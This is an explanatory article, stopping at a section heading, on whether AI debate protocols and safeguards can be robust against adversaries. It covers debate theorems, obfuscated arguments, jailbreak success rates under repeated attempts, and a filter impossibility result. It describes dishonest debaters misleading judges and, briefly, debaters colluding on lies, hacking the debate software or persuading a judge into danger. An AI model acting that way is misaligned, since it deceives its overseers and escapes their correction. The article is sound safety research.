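# Can AI debate or alignment be made robust against every adversary and misuse?

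## What it means to be robust against every adversary

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers use several methods to get truthful answers from their systems and to keep people from using those systems to cause harm. These include AI debate, in which two systems argue before a judge; alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves; and safeguards, which are meant to prevent misuse. A method is robust if it keeps working while an adversary, who may be a person or another AI system, tries to make it fail. Computer scientists have proved theorems and run experiments on how far such robustness can go, and the results seem contradictory. Some proofs guarantee that honesty wins, while others rule out whole classes of defence. Much of the apparent contradiction arises because people refer to "every adversary" without specifying what the adversary controls.

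### Debate, alignment training and safeguards

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for and against an answer, and a weaker judge, either a human or a smaller model, decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* for questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. In their example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where the judge should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to decide only the last point on which the debaters still differ, without weighing everything about both places. Debate depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and the paper treats whether this holds in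 a given setting as an empirical question.

Debate is mainly a training method. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe using the judge's verdicts as rewards, so that if honest arguments win, the systems learn to argue honestly. Researchers also use "debate" to mean a different technique, in which several models discuss a question in rounds and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes the two. The arguments about robustness concern the version with a judge.

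Alignment training adjusts a model so that its behaviour matches what its developer intends. The usual technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (Millière, 2023) lists the three standards that research has settled on for language models: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. An aligned model will explain how a vaccine works but decline to help turn a pathogen into a weapon. However, ratings are an imperfect measure of good behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model that praises a user's haiku without mentioning that the syllable count is wrong.

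A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a deployed model from giving harmful help. Safeguards include the model's own refusals and the measures developers add around it. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) imagine a developer who runs one filter (a separate program that blocks some inputs or outputs) on every request and another on every answer. The developer also suspends and then bans accounts that keep sending suspicious requests, and checks identities so that banned users cannot easily return. Someone seeking help with a weapon must get past both filters and the model's refusals without losing their account. Engineers call this layering defence-in-depth.

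### What the adversary controls

A dishonest debater can choose its statements and how to break its argument into parts, but it cannot change the protocol's rules or replace the judge. It succeeds when the judge accepts a false claim. It might exploit the judge's prejudices or build an obfuscated argument, which is a false, many-step argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find.

Users control the model's inputs and see its responses. They can rephrase a request, break it into pieces or start over. An attack succeeds when the model gives help that its safeguards should block, and an input that achieves this is called a jailbreak.

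Someone who can alter a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, has far more control. Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download these "open-weight" models and train them further on their own machine, where the developer's filters and account bans do not apply. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed the documentation of a set of open-weight models and found no mention of tamper-resistant training. Developers may do more than they document, but this finding does not suggest that tamper-resistant training is a mature defence.

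A result about one of these adversaries rarely carries over to another. For example, a protocol that defeats every dishonest debater does not address users who ask for malware. A filter that stops every attempt at misuse does not protect against a user who can run the model without it.

Even robustness against a single adversary depends on what that adversary is allowed to do. *Lecture 18* (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, illustrates this with image classifiers. Early work let the adversary change a picture only slightly, which leaves out real attacks such as stickers on a stop sign. But if the adversary may change anything, it can repaint the stop sign as a yield sign, and no classifier can do better than chance. "Every adversary" therefore always means every adversary in some class, and a claim of robustness is stronger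 when that class is wider.

### The order of "every" and "some"

The claim that every defence D has an attack A that beats it (∀D ∃A) is weaker than the claim that a single attack beats every defence (∃A ∀D). In rock-paper-scissors, only the weaker claim is true: every move has a move that beats it, but no move beats all the others. If only the weaker claim is true of AI safeguards, a developer who learns of an attack can repair the defence, the attacker then has to find a new attack, and the outcome depends on who works faster and with what resources. If the stronger claim is true, no repair can stop the attack that beats every defence. Under either claim, the attack may exist but take longer to find than any attacker has.

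Debate has this structure. Irving and colleagues write a debate of two statements as ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). This means that on question q, Alice has some statement x such that the judge H sides with her whatever reply y Bob makes. If the quantifiers were reversed, Alice could choose her statement after hearing Bob's, so she would need only some good answer to each possible reply, which is much easier.

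The same reversal separates two generations of debate protocols. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out that an earlier protocol guaranteed only that for any dishonest strategy Alice picks, Bob has a winning strategy, which may depend on Alice's in complicated ways. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium. In their protocol, Bob has a single honest strategy that works whatever Alice does, which makes honesty a dominant strategy. They expect the difference to matter in practice, because a debater in training can settle on one policy instead of continually adapting to a changing opponent.

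Proving that some model cannot be protected does not prove that no model can be. The lecture by Gluch and colleagues presents a theorem that filters running much faster than the model they guard cannot protect every model. For every honest model and honest source of prompts, there is a malicious pair that could replace them and get harmful requests past any such filter. According to the notes, this does not prove that an arbitrary deployed model is already open to jailbreaks, because the malicious model in the theorem is a wrapper around an honest one, built to cooperate with whoever writes the prompts.

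### Completeness, soundness and the kinds of guarantee

Theorists require a correct debate protocol to be both complete and sound. Completeness guarantees that an honest debater defending a true claim can win, and soundness guarantees that a false claim loses whatever its defender does. Each is trivial to achieve without the other, since a judge who accepts everything gives perfect completeness and a judge who rejects everything gives perfect soundness. Similarly, a filter that blocks every request never lets a harmful one through, so the theorem in the lecture has to require filters to let honest prompts pass.

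How much a designer can guarantee depends on how they define completeness and soundness. The lecture describes a defence for classifiers, published by Goldwasser and co-workers in 2020, in which the classifier may answer "I do not know". Completeness means that it rarely abstains on ordinary inputs, and soundness means that, with high probability, it is either right or abstains on adversarial inputs. Under these definitions, and for problems where the true labelling belongs to a sufficiently simple class of rules, the defence holds even if the adversary is not limited to small changes. So robustness against a very wide class of adversaries is sometimes provable if the designer accepts a less demanding goal.

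Both guarantees usually come as probabilities. One theorem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, which means the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. If the debaters repeat the debate 101 times, with fresh randomness each time, and the majority verdict counts, the correct side wins about 98% of the time. More repetitions can bring that figure as close to 100% as desired.

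A worst-case guarantee holds for every question, while an average-case guarantee holds over a distribution of questions and allows some individual answers to be wrong. Suppose a protocol gets 99.9% of 100,000 questions right. That is an excellent record if the questions arrive at random, but an adversary who can choose the question will look for one of the 100 failures and ask it repeatedly. Li and colleagues claim a worst-case guarantee for their protocol, whose predecessor had only an average-case one.

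Average-case guarantees are still useful where a few mistakes can do only limited damage. Buhl and colleagues base their safety argument on an upper limit to the fraction of wrong answers, and they restrict it to such settings, which they call low-stakes. Their example is an AI system that does research inside a data centre with no outside connection. The same limit would provide little assurance if a single wrong answer could be catastrophic.

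Black-box access means being able to ask a system questions and see its answers, but not to inspect how it works. Most users of a commercial chatbot have black-box access, while people who download a model's weights have more. In the theory of debate, the human judge is the black box. A protocol can query the judge but cannot inspect the process that produces the judgments. Li and colleagues prove that under this restriction, no protocol can do substantially better than theirs on the problems they study. They stress that the proof depends on the restriction.

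### What an impossibility theorem establishes

An impossibility theorem applies to a formal model, which defines what the AI system, the adversary and the defence may do and what counts as success. Its conclusion is certain when the model's assumptions hold, but if any of them fails, the theorem leaves open whether robustness is possible.

The filter theorem shows how much a result can depend on its assumptions. Its proof assumes that the filter uses substantially less computation than the model, that harmful prompts are a tiny share of all possible prompts, and that nobody can quickly solve a certain type of cryptographic puzzle, even with many computers in parallel. The last assumption is a conjecture, though a well-regarded one. The theorem doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model, but Gluch and colleagues observe that such a filter would itself need to be aligned.

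The list of assumptions may be the most useful part for an engineer, since it shows what would have to change. Li and colleagues interpret their own lower bound as showing that further progress within their framework requires no longer treating the judge as a black box. Proofs that a method works need the same scrutiny, because a protocol's perfect soundness holds only for judges and debaters who behave as the definitions require.

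Millière contends that alignment is intrinsically hard for language models because their ability to learn a task from the text in front of them makes them both useful and vulnerable to malicious instructions. This argument for impossibility is an explanation of observed failures rather than a theorem, so new evidence can strengthen or weaken it.

### Why a low failure rate is no guarantee

Suppose that each attempt to get past a safeguard succeeds with probability 0.001, independently of all the others. A tester who tries once will almost certainly report that the safeguard held. The probability that N attempts all fail is 0.999^N, so 10,000 attempts succeed at least once with probability

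1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%.

After 693 attempts, the attacker is more likely than not to have succeeded at least once. To keep the chance of any success in 10,000 attempts below 1%, the developer would have to cut the failure rate to about one in a million. Repetition helps the attacker here because one success is enough, whereas in the 101 debates it helped the judge, who needed only a majority.

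Banning the attacker after five attempts cuts the chance of success to about 0.5%, but an attacker who can open 1,000 accounts has 5,000 attempts and is back at 99.3%. The strength of the ban depends on how hard it is to replace a banned account, which Clymer and colleagues propose to measure. One group of testers attacks the safeguards, another tries to get around the identity checks, and the developer adds the time lost to each ban to the time an attacker would need. The ban works only if the developer notices failed attempts, and it cannot stop attacks on a model running on somebody else's computer.

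The assumption that attempts are independent can also fail. If an attack either always works or never works, and the chance that it always works is one in a thousand, then 10,000 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Dependence can also help the attacker, who may learn from failures and reuse a success. The extreme case is a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly all harmful requests in a domain.

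Real systems probably lie between these cases. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the chance of success vary between harmful requests according to a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for probabilities with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests on which all N attempts fail then shrinks roughly as N^(−α), far slower than exponentially. If α is 0.4, a value from one of the paper's simulations, and β is set so that the average chance per attempt is still 0.001, the attacker succeeds on about 73% of requests after 10,000 attempts, not 99.995%. Results from only a few attempts can also mislead about which attack is more dangerous. In the paper's tests against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one method succeeded less often than another with a single attempt but more often with 15.

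A published success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the attempts relate to each other. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half of the time when given 10 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 6.7%, and at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time. If instead half of the requests succeeded on the first attempt and the other half never did, attackers given 100 attempts would still succeed only half of the time.

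Layers of defence also work better when their failures are independent. Three safeguards that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a thousand if their failures are unrelated, but they will still miss one in ten if the same attacks defeat all three.

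## The first debate proof and the arguments nobody can check

The 2018 paper that proposed debate also contained the first theorem about it. Irving and colleagues gave the debaters unlimited computing power and replaced the human judge with an arbitrary program that runs in polynomial time. This means the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, which computer scientists use as a rough definition of a feasible computation. The theorem describes how much such a judge can learn from the two debaters.

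### From one checkable claim to PSPACE

A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer only questions in the class P. If an AI system can give the judge a proposed solution, the judge can also settle questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. Letting an opponent reply further widens the range of questions the judge can settle, as does each additional round. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any question in PSPACE.

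PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a cap on the number of moves. A program can explore every line of play in turn, reusing the same memory, but on a full-size board the search would never finish in practice.

The proof is short. By a standard theorem, every PSPACE question is equivalent to a formula of the form

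∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …),

where H is a polynomial-time check. Alice chooses the values that follow each "there is", Bob chooses those that follow each "for all", and the judge computes H. If the formula is true, Alice can win whatever Bob says. If it is false, Bob can win whatever Alice says. With optimal play the correct side always wins, so completeness and soundness are both perfect.

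Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and her two counts must add up to 173, so at least one is false. She might say 98 below 512 and 75 above, when the true count below 512 is 97. Bob points to the lower half, Alice splits it again, and after ten rounds they disagree about whether a single number, say 91, is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, sees that it isn't prime, and rules against Alice. If she had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no false count to point to. Each round halves the range, so a debate about all numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits takes only 1,000 rounds.

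The same halving works for any long computation. Alice states what the computer's memory holds at the midpoint, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step. The judge can read each memory state because problems in PSPACE need only a polynomial amount of memory.

These debates are short because Bob always knows which half is false. In the prime example, he needs the true counts to know this. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of n binary digits. For 1,000 digits, that is 2^500 steps, far beyond any computer. The proof assumes that the honest debater can find the flaw, however hard that is. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

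### Debates between people

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people took the place of AI systems. Debaters who understood physics argued about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics* in front of judges who did not. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. One puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes. Early debates did not work reliably, even with motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

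In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could dodge questions and draw attention away from the weak part of an argument. The team therefore wrote rules that narrowed each round to one disputed claim, much as in the proof. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous wording. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement increases if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but not if it means the ice and air together. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument the opponent attacked.

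Cross-examination addresses this by letting the honest debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made the statement. The copy does not know which part of the argument is under attack, so it cannot tailor its answer. Nobody can copy a person, so the team devised substitutes, such as letting debaters go back and change their moves after an unexpected answer. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

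A small experiment in the 2018 paper also suggests that honest debaters do better when the liar must commit to a specific claim. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, and a third program judged after seeing only six pixels, which the debaters chose. With six random pixels and no debate, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. The honest side won 74.4% of debates when the liar didn't have to name a digit, and 88.9% when it had to name one at the start.

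The OpenAI team found no such fix for its next problem. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side could find. Barnes and colleagues had already described an early case, in which Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction both jets must reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue that one jet would go further by using Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed. The honest side could not point to the flaw in that argument.

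The experimental evidence for this problem is qualitative and weaker than the logical case for it. Barnes and Christiano wrote that, as far as they could tell, they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, but they reported no win rates. Barnes told Filan (2021) in an interview that the team had written and reviewed some of these arguments but had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works.

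### One error in 10,000 steps

Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that seems as likely to be true as false. She then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two sub-claims is false, but Bob does not know which, because that depends on whether A is true. Alice can split each sub-claim in a similar way. Barnes and Christiano show that exactly one of the four resulting claims is false, that each is equally likely to be the false one, and that the splitting can continue to any depth.

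After 13 rounds of splitting, the argument has 8,192 steps. Suppose we round that up to 10,000 steps, all plausible but one of them wrong. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, but he can honestly say only that any particular step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the wrong one. If he has to guess which half to dispute in each round, he will almost always lead the judge to a true statement. If the judge instead checks 100 random steps, the chance of finding the error is 1%. A 95% chance requires checking 9,500 steps.

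Irving and colleagues proposed training two copies of the same model against each other to keep the debaters equally strong. That does not solve this problem, because Alice is no more able than her opponent here, since she does not know where the error is either.

Now suppose that Alice defends a true claim with 10,000 correct steps, and a dishonest Bob replies that there must be an error somewhere but he can't find it. This looks almost the same to the judge as the previous case. There is a long argument, a step that survives inspection, and two debaters who disagree about the rest. A judge who trusts such arguments will always accept the true claim but will also accept the false one 99.99% of the time, while a judge who distrusts them will reject both.

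Accepting only some of these arguments does not help either. If the judge accepts with probability p whenever the inspected step is correct, the true claim wins with probability p and the false one with probability 0.9999p. The gap between completeness and soundness is

p − 0.9999p = 0.0001p,

which is at most 1 in 10,000. Repeating a debate 101 times was enough to turn odds of 3/5 against 2/5 into near certainty. Here the judge would need about 46,000 independent debates for a 99% chance of seeing the error, whereas reading the argument once from beginning to end would reveal it.

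A judge might hope to recognise obfuscated arguments by their style. Barnes and Christiano discuss a debate about whether RSA-2048, a very large number used as a test in cryptography, has any prime factors. The honest debater shows that it does by citing a primality test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. Reliably telling which half of that claim is false would amount to factoring RSA-2048, which is far harder than showing that it has factors. Barnes and Christiano do not expect this particular trick to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain the difference in difficulty.

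Dishonest physics arguments are harder to tell apart from honest ones, which can also be long and depend on every step. In Barnes and Christiano's examples of honest arguments, fewer than half of the branches already added up to around 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a claim to favour the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect. An expert who has worked through many similar problems may sense that an argument is suspicious, but it is difficult to convey that experience to a layperson in a debate.

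The dilemma does not arise for arguments short enough to check in full, or for robust arguments, whose conclusions are wrong only if many of their steps are wrong. If a false conclusion required at least 100 errors among the 10,000 steps, checking 300 random steps would find at least one error about 95% of the time. Later protocols, such as prover-estimator debate, rely on this kind of robustness. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions cannot be based on arguments short or robust enough to avoid the dilemma.

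They conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate can be trusted only for problems in MA, not for all of PSPACE. A problem is in MA if someone can write a polynomial-length proof that a polynomial-time judge can check using random numbers.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras remove the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. They call their debates doubly efficient because they limit the work of both the honest debater and the judge. For a task of T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, only slightly more than the task takes. In the simplest version, the number of human judgments does not grow with T. The dishonest debater may still use unlimited computing power.

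The task takes the form of a program, which may be a set of written instructions. Some of its steps call for human judgment, such as deciding whether a scientific study has a clear flaw. The debaters predict what people would say, and the judge can ask actual people. If human judgments are always consistent, the protocol with cross-examination has three steps:

1. Alice carries out the whole program and writes down every step, including her predictions of human judgments.
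2. Bob carries out the program too. He names one step that he claims is wrong and the earlier entries on which it depends.
3. The judge reads only that step and those entries, and checks the step with at most one human judgment. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it is not.

Cross-examination here means that participants can question separate copies of a debater and that the judge may read only selected parts of what the debaters write. It lets the judge check only a single step of the computation. Without it, the debaters repeatedly halve the computation, and the judge has to read its state at every midpoint. A program of a million steps has about 20 such midpoints, and each state may be long.

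The protocol works because a wrong final answer requires at least one wrong step. Bob can find that step by running the program himself and comparing his results with Alice's. If Alice is honest, every step will pass. A dishonest Alice gains nothing by hiding an error among 10,000 steps, because Bob can check them all and the judge has to read only the one he names.

### When human judgments are uncertain

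People disagree, so the main theorem treats each human judgment as random, with some probability of a "yes". Alice states this probability at each step, and the debaters then draw the answer at random. A debater who made the draw alone could cheat, so each asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point, which is uniformly random as long as at least one debater is honest. Bob can stop the debate at any step to dispute Alice's probability, and the judge then collects many human judgments on that question.

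The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose Alice leaves out a study and says there is a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge sends the question to human raters. Alice wins if the share of raters who find such a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

A dishonest Alice might still get away with many errors that are each too small to detect. For example, a plan that succeeds only if 10,000 checks all pass, each with probability 0.9999, succeeds about 37% of the time. If Alice states every probability as 0.99999, the plan appears to succeed about 90% of the time, although each number is off by only 0.00009.

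The theorem therefore requires the program to be K-Lipschitz, which limits how much small changes in human judgments can affect the answer. If M is the program, O stands for the true human judgments and O′ for any alternative set, the condition is

|P(M answers yes with O) − P(M answers yes with O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ in the probability of a "yes" to any one question).

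For the plan with 10,000 checks, K must be at least about 6,000. For a program that reports one of its judgments, chosen at random, K is about 1.

The judge needs a number of human judgments that grows with K², so the protocol saves effort only if K is well below √T, which is 100 when there are 10,000 steps. A constant number of judgments can still be large. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million samples of the disputed judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use different constants in a computer-checked version of the proof, and a tighter analysis could probably reduce the number considerably. As it stands, the theorem is evidence that such a protocol can exist, but it doesn't show that one can be run with a practical number of judgments.

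### Computations too long to write out

Doubly-efficient debate requires the honest debater to carry out the whole computation in steps that a person could judge. Alice may also propose her own solution, such as a plan, if she can write out a complete argument for it. This covers the MA-type problems that Barnes and Christiano thought limited debaters could handle, with far less human effort when K is small, but it does not cover the rest of PSPACE.

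An AI system may know things that would take too long to justify. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the protocol, considers a system that has learned fast rules of thumb from its training data. A justification that people could check might be as long as the data. The theorem still applies in principle, but the honest debater would have to write out the whole justification.

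One possible repair is to expand only the disputed part. Alice writes a short record that uses her rules of thumb, Bob names a step, and Alice breaks that step down into smaller steps that a person can judge. If the record has 10,000 steps and each breaks down into another 10,000, Alice writes 20,000 steps instead of 100 million. However, the short record may include answers to questions that neither debater can settle. If one of those answers is false and Bob does not know which, he does not know which step to ask Alice to expand, so the problem of obfuscated arguments returns.

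The post explores a way for Bob to expose the bluff. In the factoring example, he can multiply two primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If she gives a wrong answer instead of admitting she does not know, he can prove the answer wrong. This works only if Bob can invent a question along with its answer, and if Alice cannot tell the invented question from a real one. Bob cannot feasibly invent such a pair for some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse. The post leaves open which problems the method could cover.

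### Which adversaries each protocol withstands

The protocols differ mainly in what the honest debater must be able to do to defeat a dishonest one.

| Protocol | Withstands | Does not withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Debate as proposed in 2018 | Any dishonest debater, if the honest debater has unlimited computing power and the problem is in PSPACE | An obfuscated argument, if the honest debater's computing power is limited |
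| Debate with cross-examination, 2020 | Debaters who shift the meaning of their claims; in theory, any dishonest debater on problems in NEXP, if the honest debater has unlimited computing power | An obfuscated argument, if the honest debater's computing power is limited |
| Doubly-efficient debate, 2023 | A dishonest debater with unlimited computing power, if the honest debater can carry out the whole computation and, where judgments are uncertain, the program is K-Lipschitz | False claims that the honest debater could refute only with a computation too long to carry out |

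All three also depend on the debaters remaining opponents. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but warned that the two could then collude on consistent lies. They also worried that a sufficiently strong system might hack the software that runs the debate so that both sides always win, or talk a human judge into doing something dangerous. The theorems assume fixed rules and a fixed judge, so they do not cover these attacks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their guarantee holds when the judge is wrong about some questions.

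## Debate restricted to stable arguments, and its proven minimum cost

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by making the honest debater write out every step, which is impossible when the argument is too long. Two later protocols again follow a single branch of the argument. Both let Bob win without finding the flaw, but they limit which arguments an honest Alice can use.

### Estimates instead of accusations

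*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a debate between a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob. Alice splits a claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Each estimate may depend on how the earlier sub-claims turn out. Alice then picks a sub-claim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and splits that sub-claim further. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly.

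Alice scores by predicting the direction of Bob's errors. After each split, the protocol calculates the claim's probability from Bob's new estimates and compares it with the estimate he gave for the same claim one round earlier. Alice gains in proportion to the gap if the two differ in the direction she named, and loses if they differ in the other direction. In the last round, the human's judgment replaces Bob's new estimates. Alice also receives a small initial reward, which is larger on average the more probable Bob considers her answer to the original question. Bob's score is always the negative of hers.

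Suppose Alice defends a false claim with 100 sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each sub-claim is 99% likely to be true, that exactly one is false, and that the claim as a whole therefore fails. If Alice objects that 99% is too low for some sub-claim, she gains 0.01 with probability 0.99 and loses 0.99 with probability 0.01. Her expected gain is

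0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to reviewing a program that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The reviewer can be fairly sure it has bugs without being able to point to one, and the programmer probably doesn't know where they are either.

### The stability condition

But a dishonest Bob can say the same things about a true claim. Suppose all 100 sub-claims are true and the claim depends on every one. If Bob again says that exactly one is false, he is completely wrong about the claim but only one percentage point off on each sub-claim, so Alice can gain very little by challenging any of his estimates.

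An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the sub-claims change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. In the example, ρ is 100. If the conclusion needed only a majority of the 100 sub-claims to be true, Bob would have to be off by about 50 percentage points on at least one of them to deny it, and ρ would be about 2.

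The available reward also grows by a factor of ρ each round, so Bob never gains more by hiding an error in one round than he loses when he finally has to tell the truth or face the human judge. With d levels of splitting, an honest Alice can expect a score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 1/256.

The original version of the paper required ρ to be below 1, so that errors would shrink as they passed from the sub-claims up to the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since revised the paper, also fixing an error in the main theorem. The current version allows a larger ρ but needs more debates to produce a useful training signal. The number of debates grows as ρ^d. It would grow as q^d if Bob chose among q sub-claims at random in each round.

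Stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports each basic claim. Alice can then combine the evidence by majority vote, a technique that goes back to John von Neumann's work on error correction. However, the protocol does not check that the evidence is independent. If ten studies use the same faulty dataset, one mistake can overturn all ten, and a vote among them is much less stable than it looks. The safety of the result therefore depends on establishing independence some other way.

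### A guarantee on average

Soundness does not require Alice's argument to be stable. For every strategy Alice might use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob has a reply that limits her average score to

P(Alice is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that Bob can shrink by using more computation. An Alice who answers 90% of questions correctly can therefore average at most about 90% of the score that honesty guarantees. Training on this score rewards correct answers, but the score in any one debate may be misleading. The guarantee also has the Stackelberg form, since Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against an opponent who has adapted to her.

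The proof builds Bob's strategy by repeatedly correcting a set of estimates, which at first treat every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever Alice has a way to tell the estimates from the truth, the next correction removes that advantage. After a limited number of corrections, Alice can hardly do better than chance at predicting Bob's errors.

Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because each correction uses the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but finding him in training requires another method, and Guan and Hou later attempted this in *When Debate Fails*. The bound on the size of Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion when each step has ten sub-claims.

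Bob also needs to know roughly what Alice knows. In the comments on their post, Irving wrote that if Alice were a much stronger model, she could find arguments Bob could not defend against. The theorem avoids this by letting Bob use Alice's abilities to form his estimates.

### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who had reported the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. But she thought it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for debates of this kind. She had always seen them as a threat to completeness, since a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She wanted a way to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and she did not think the protocol provided one for the examples in her original post.

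Barnes pointed out that the 2025 version of the stability condition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a mathematical proof in which every step must be correct. A debater might therefore know a long, correct proof and still be unable to win with it. The current version allows such proofs, but the cost of defending one grows with the number of steps.

Barnes thought debate might still work if the problem rarely comes up in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most claims or because debaters who know something usually have a short, stable argument for it. She thought counterexamples to the second possibility were easy to find. For example, a model that learns to translate without paired examples may have no compact evidence that a translation is right. But she allowed that such cases might be rare, and that honest debaters in her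 experiments could have made more use of independent evidence.

The other way is a protocol that detects when the debaters would know which part of an argument is wrong. In the RSA-2048 example, such a protocol could reject the argument about factors but accept the long argument about the primality test, because a debater who understands the test can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma about it is true.

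Irving agreed with her comment and added that later experiments had lacked the statistical power to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, who has also worked on debate theory, suggested that the result should still matter to people who had not realised that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Barnes's objection seems right about usefulness, since nobody has shown that most important questions have stable arguments. The protocol still improves safety, because training does not reward a dishonest debater for defending a false claim when the only available argument is unstable, although an honest debater may then fail to establish a true one.

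### Picking one sub-claim at random

Li and colleagues later designed a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Bob no longer estimates probabilities. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for deciding a claim from the answers to its sub-claims, such as a majority vote. They also agree on the number of levels d and a maximum sensitivity ρ, which limits how easily errors in the sub-claims may overturn the conclusion. Alice answers the original question, and each level then has three steps:

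1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims and says whether each is true. She loses immediately if the agreed rule, applied to her answers, does not give the conclusion she is defending.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. She loses immediately if the sensitivity is above the maximum.
3. If it is not, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.

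After d levels, a human judges the one remaining claim. Alice wins if her answer agrees with the human's. Otherwise, Bob wins.

Li and colleagues imagine an AI agent that has done a social science project and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. People would accept this if most published papers in the field were correct and supported it, so each sub-claim concerns one paper. If Alice says two thirds of the papers support the assumption, she can be wrong about the conclusion only if she is wrong about many papers, and Bob has a good chance of picking one of them. If she says 50 of 99 do, a single mistake could reverse the conclusion, and Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive.

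### Sensitivity as a linear program

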